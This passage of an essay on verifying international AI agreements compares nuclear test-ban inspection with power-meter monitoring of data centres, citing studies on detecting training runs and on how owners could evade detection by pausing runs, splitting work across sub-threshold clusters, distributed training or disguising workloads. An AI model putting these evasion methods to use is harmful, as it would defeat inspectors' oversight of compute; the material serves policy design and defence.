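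A meter alone leaves plenty of room for hidden work, though. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies with the number format and the data. An owner can therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the largest hidden workload that a power meter cannot exclude, as a fraction β of what the machine could do at full speed. If energy is the only constraint,

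β = *h* × (*r*high − *r*low) / *r*hidden + an allowance for overheads

where *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*high and *r*low are the most and the least energy that one declared operation might take, and *r*hidden is the least that a hidden one might take. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden work takes 0.8. Leaving out overheads, β is 0.5 × 0.4/0.8, or 0.25. The owner could hide work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

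For Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case β of 1.16. It exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a coarser, faster number format than the declared work. For a schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work, β was at least 0.41. When inspectors can also re-run the declared work and apply every other check in the paper, β falls to 0.059. All these figures assume that the declared work ran.

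If the same fractions held for 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, an owner could hide 10^26 operations in about 56 days at 0.41 but would need about 13 months at 0.059. Letting inspectors re-run samples of the work would therefore be a useful substitute if an owner refused network taps. The test ban lets the inspected state choose the substitute and sets no deadline. An AI agreement could list acceptable substitutes, let the inspectors choose among them, set a deadline, and record a missed deadline as a refusal.

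### An alarm that answers one question

This instrument is a hypothetical example, not a published design. An agreement might forbid undeclared training runs above 10^26 operations. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, 50,000 chips would reach the limit in about 58 days and 5,000 chips in about 579. The instrument would report only whether a group of 5,000 or more chips had worked together for over a day.

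The device could recognise chips working on the same training run by the rhythm of their power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that these chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. The pace drifts over seconds to hours as parts overheat or slow down. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so all the chips in one run should drift together. The device would meter each block of 500 chips and look for blocks that kept to the same changing rhythm. If ten blocks did so for more than 24 hours, it would report "yes" and erase the readings.

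Kimpson and colleagues used one meter for a whole facility, so they did not test whether meters can group blocks in this way. They followed the drifting rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Using five minutes of readings from a computer model of a data centre, rather than a real one, they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

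The device would never receive weights, code or customers' questions. It would also discard some of what the meters show, such as the exact number of chips in use and the length of each training step, which depends partly on the size of the model. A year of daily reports would still show when each large run began and ended, and War on the Rocks warns that even summary reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Monthly reports would reveal less, but a run on 50,000 chips that began just after one report would be about half finished by the next, 30 days later.

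With daily reports, the alarm would go off when that run had done less than 2 per cent of its work. An early alarm matters because once a model is finished, its owner can copy it and inspectors can no longer prevent anything. Like caesium-137 in the soil, a "yes" would be a reason to look further, not proof of a violation. A group of 5,000 chips working together for two days would set off the alarm after doing only about 0.35 per cent of the forbidden amount, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

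### Ways around the alarm

The easiest way to defeat this device would be to interrupt the run. An owner could run 50,000 chips for 23 hours at a time, with a one-hour pause between sessions. No session would last a day, and the run would take 60 days instead of 58. The designer could prevent this fairly easily by having the device add up the hours over a month.

Splitting the work is harder to stop. Eleven groups of about 4,545 chips could each train a copy of the model and combine their results from time to time. No group would reach the threshold. The run would still take 58 days if splitting caused no loss of efficiency, and only 87 days if it required 50% more computing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods like this that still work when only some of the groups can combine their results at a given time. In some settings they outperform ordinary training,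 and they become more effective as models grow.

The designer could lower the threshold to 500 chips, but the owner could then use 101 smaller groups. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters makes tracking chips harder and more intrusive. It also suggests limiting these clusters' memory or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled owner might disguise the transfers.

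*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a training run lasts at most two years and uses nodes no more powerful than 16 H100 chips, linked by ordinary home internet connections. At the speed assumed here, 10^26 operations would take about 250 such nodes, ignoring any losses. An alarm inside one data centre could not detect such a run, so inspectors would have to find the nodes by tracking chips.

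Within a single site, the device could add up the time that chips spend on work that looks like training, whatever the size of the group. It would then catch the eleven groups, but it would also come closer to measuring the owner's total research effort, which the owner would probably want to hide.

An owner could also change the training method to hide the rhythm. Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective against their tracker. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the tracker detected at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, the 58-day run would take between 112 and 212 days. Nobody has shown that a large model would need the same proportion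 of extra computing.

Measurements on a real chip also suggest that disguising AI training makes it much slower. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Their improved detector still caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises.

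The fourth disguise mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small set of extra weights (LoRA). The detector caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the short dip in power during an update, which raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. However, they worked with a single chip, and LoRA adapts an existing model rather than training a new one.

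Cankaya would object to an alarm of this kind even if nobody could evade it. Cankaya argues in the draft that broad totals, such as the amount of computing used for training, are not enough to rule out secret AI development, because governments may also want to control which models run and what people use them for. The alarm would suit little more than a simple limit on the size of training runs.

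### When the signs keep changing

Niobium-95 will always emit gamma rays at 766 keV, whereas the signs of AI training depend on chips and programs that companies keep changing. Rahman and Tajdari's results are somewhat reassuring. They took nine chip models from four generations and tested their classifier on each one after training it on the other eight. It was always right on eight of the models and more than 99 per cent accurate on the other.

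The classifier did much worse when it was trained on only one consumer graphics card, and its error rate on data-centre chips was then often above 50%. Inspectors would therefore need recordings from many kinds of chip. All nine chip models were made by Nvidia, so the results are little guide to how well the method would work on another company's design.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training will continue to take about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. This is because, after running the text through the model, the chips have to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust its weights. But a power meter doesn't measure how much text was processed, so an owner who was training a model could claim that the chips had answered three times as many questions instead. The argument is much stronger if inspectors have a reliable count of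 how much text the chips produced.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the line between training and inference may also stop being a reliable basis for rules, because models increasingly gain ability from extra computation while they answer. Test-ban inspectors do not have this problem, because new techniques will not change what counts as a nuclear explosion.

### A crime without debris

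After a nuclear test, zirconium-95 stays in the ground for months even if the state wants to hide it, while a training run may leave only files. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* says that companies constantly save logs of their experiments, and that giving inspectors access to them would probably be simple. Inspectors could learn a lot from an honest company's logs, but a dishonest company could delete or rewrite its logs before the inspectors arrived.

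The hashes in Cankaya's design are a better solution because they are recorded while the chips are running. If the owner later deleted the data, it could not answer a challenge, and if it altered the data, the hashes would not match. The inspectors might never learn what the chips had done, but they would know that data was missing or altered. Unlike radioactive debris, hashes do not decay. However, the method only works where someone has already installed the taps. Inspectors who arrived at an undeclared data centre after the run might find only chips and cables.

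A missing record can also have an innocent cause, such as a software fault. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, which would end with a decision on whether the cause was an error or cheating. The test ban also has stages, but it has no rule for settling a dispute over a broken seal or a faulty detector.

### Watching all the time

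The test ban has a sensor network that runs all the time, as AI monitoring might, although its inspectors would come only after a suspicious event. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar global network for AI, which would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections as a second layer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also includes short-notice inspections when there is a suspicion, modelled on those for chemical weapons.

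A seismic station in another country reveals little about a weapons plant, whereas a meter on a data centre's power cable collects information about the owner every day. Constant monitoring also produces more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues report results for a full day of readings at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, monitoring 100 sites would produce about 36 false alarms a year, or one every ten days.

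No council could vote on every unusual reading. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let such readings trigger a challenge automatically, partly because states are reluctant to accuse a country that a great power protects. But if every alarm led to an inspection, inspectors would spend much of their time visiting innocent companies. A first alarm could instead trigger a request for an explanation, as the test ban allows, and then a re-run of some of that day's work. Inspectors would travel only if the explanation and re-run did not account for the alarm.

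### When the secret is the evidence

The zirconium that test-ban inspectors look for and the uranium that a state wants to hide are different elements, so an energy window can separate them. In a data centre, the weights that would prove which model the owner trained are also the owner's most valuable secret, so no equivalent filter can hide the secret and still show the evidence.

Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques as a possible solution. They let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other side that the right program ran on the right data, while revealing only the result. Until such proofs mature, Cankaya treats them as a backup and relies on isolated computers that both sides guard. War on the Rocks reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could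 keep its secrets from a hostile government.

Measurements from a power cable can reveal more than an inspector should learn. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research by others that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, and even the text that users had typed. Their own probe took ten million readings a second, five million times as many as the facility meter needs. A meter built to take only two readings a second would restrict measurement in hardware, because no software could recover detail that the meter never recorded. Nobody seems to have measured how much such a slow meter would still reveal.

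### Thirty years without a settled instrument

The test ban opened for signature in 1996, but the equipment list is still a draft, and states do not seem to have chosen the level of restriction that Britton and Davies were waiting for in 2019. This is partly because the treaty's entry into force has been delayed, but the negotiators also chose to leave both questions for later. That choice lets any government that dislikes inspections delay them in a technical committee without openly opposing them.

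An AI agreement with the same gap might be out of date before the first inspection. War on the Rocks notes that the group of scientists who did the preparatory work for the test ban's verification system took two decades, and argues that work on AI verification cannot take that long. It proposes short rounds of joint testing to find out what each tool detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. These tests could begin unofficially before any negotiation.

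The agreement itself could also include an initial equipment list and a default level of restriction, both in force from the first day. A technical body could revise them by majority vote, and the old rules would apply until it agreed on new ones. A state that wanted stricter limits on the instruments would then have to persuade others to adopt them, and could not obtain them by stalling the talks.
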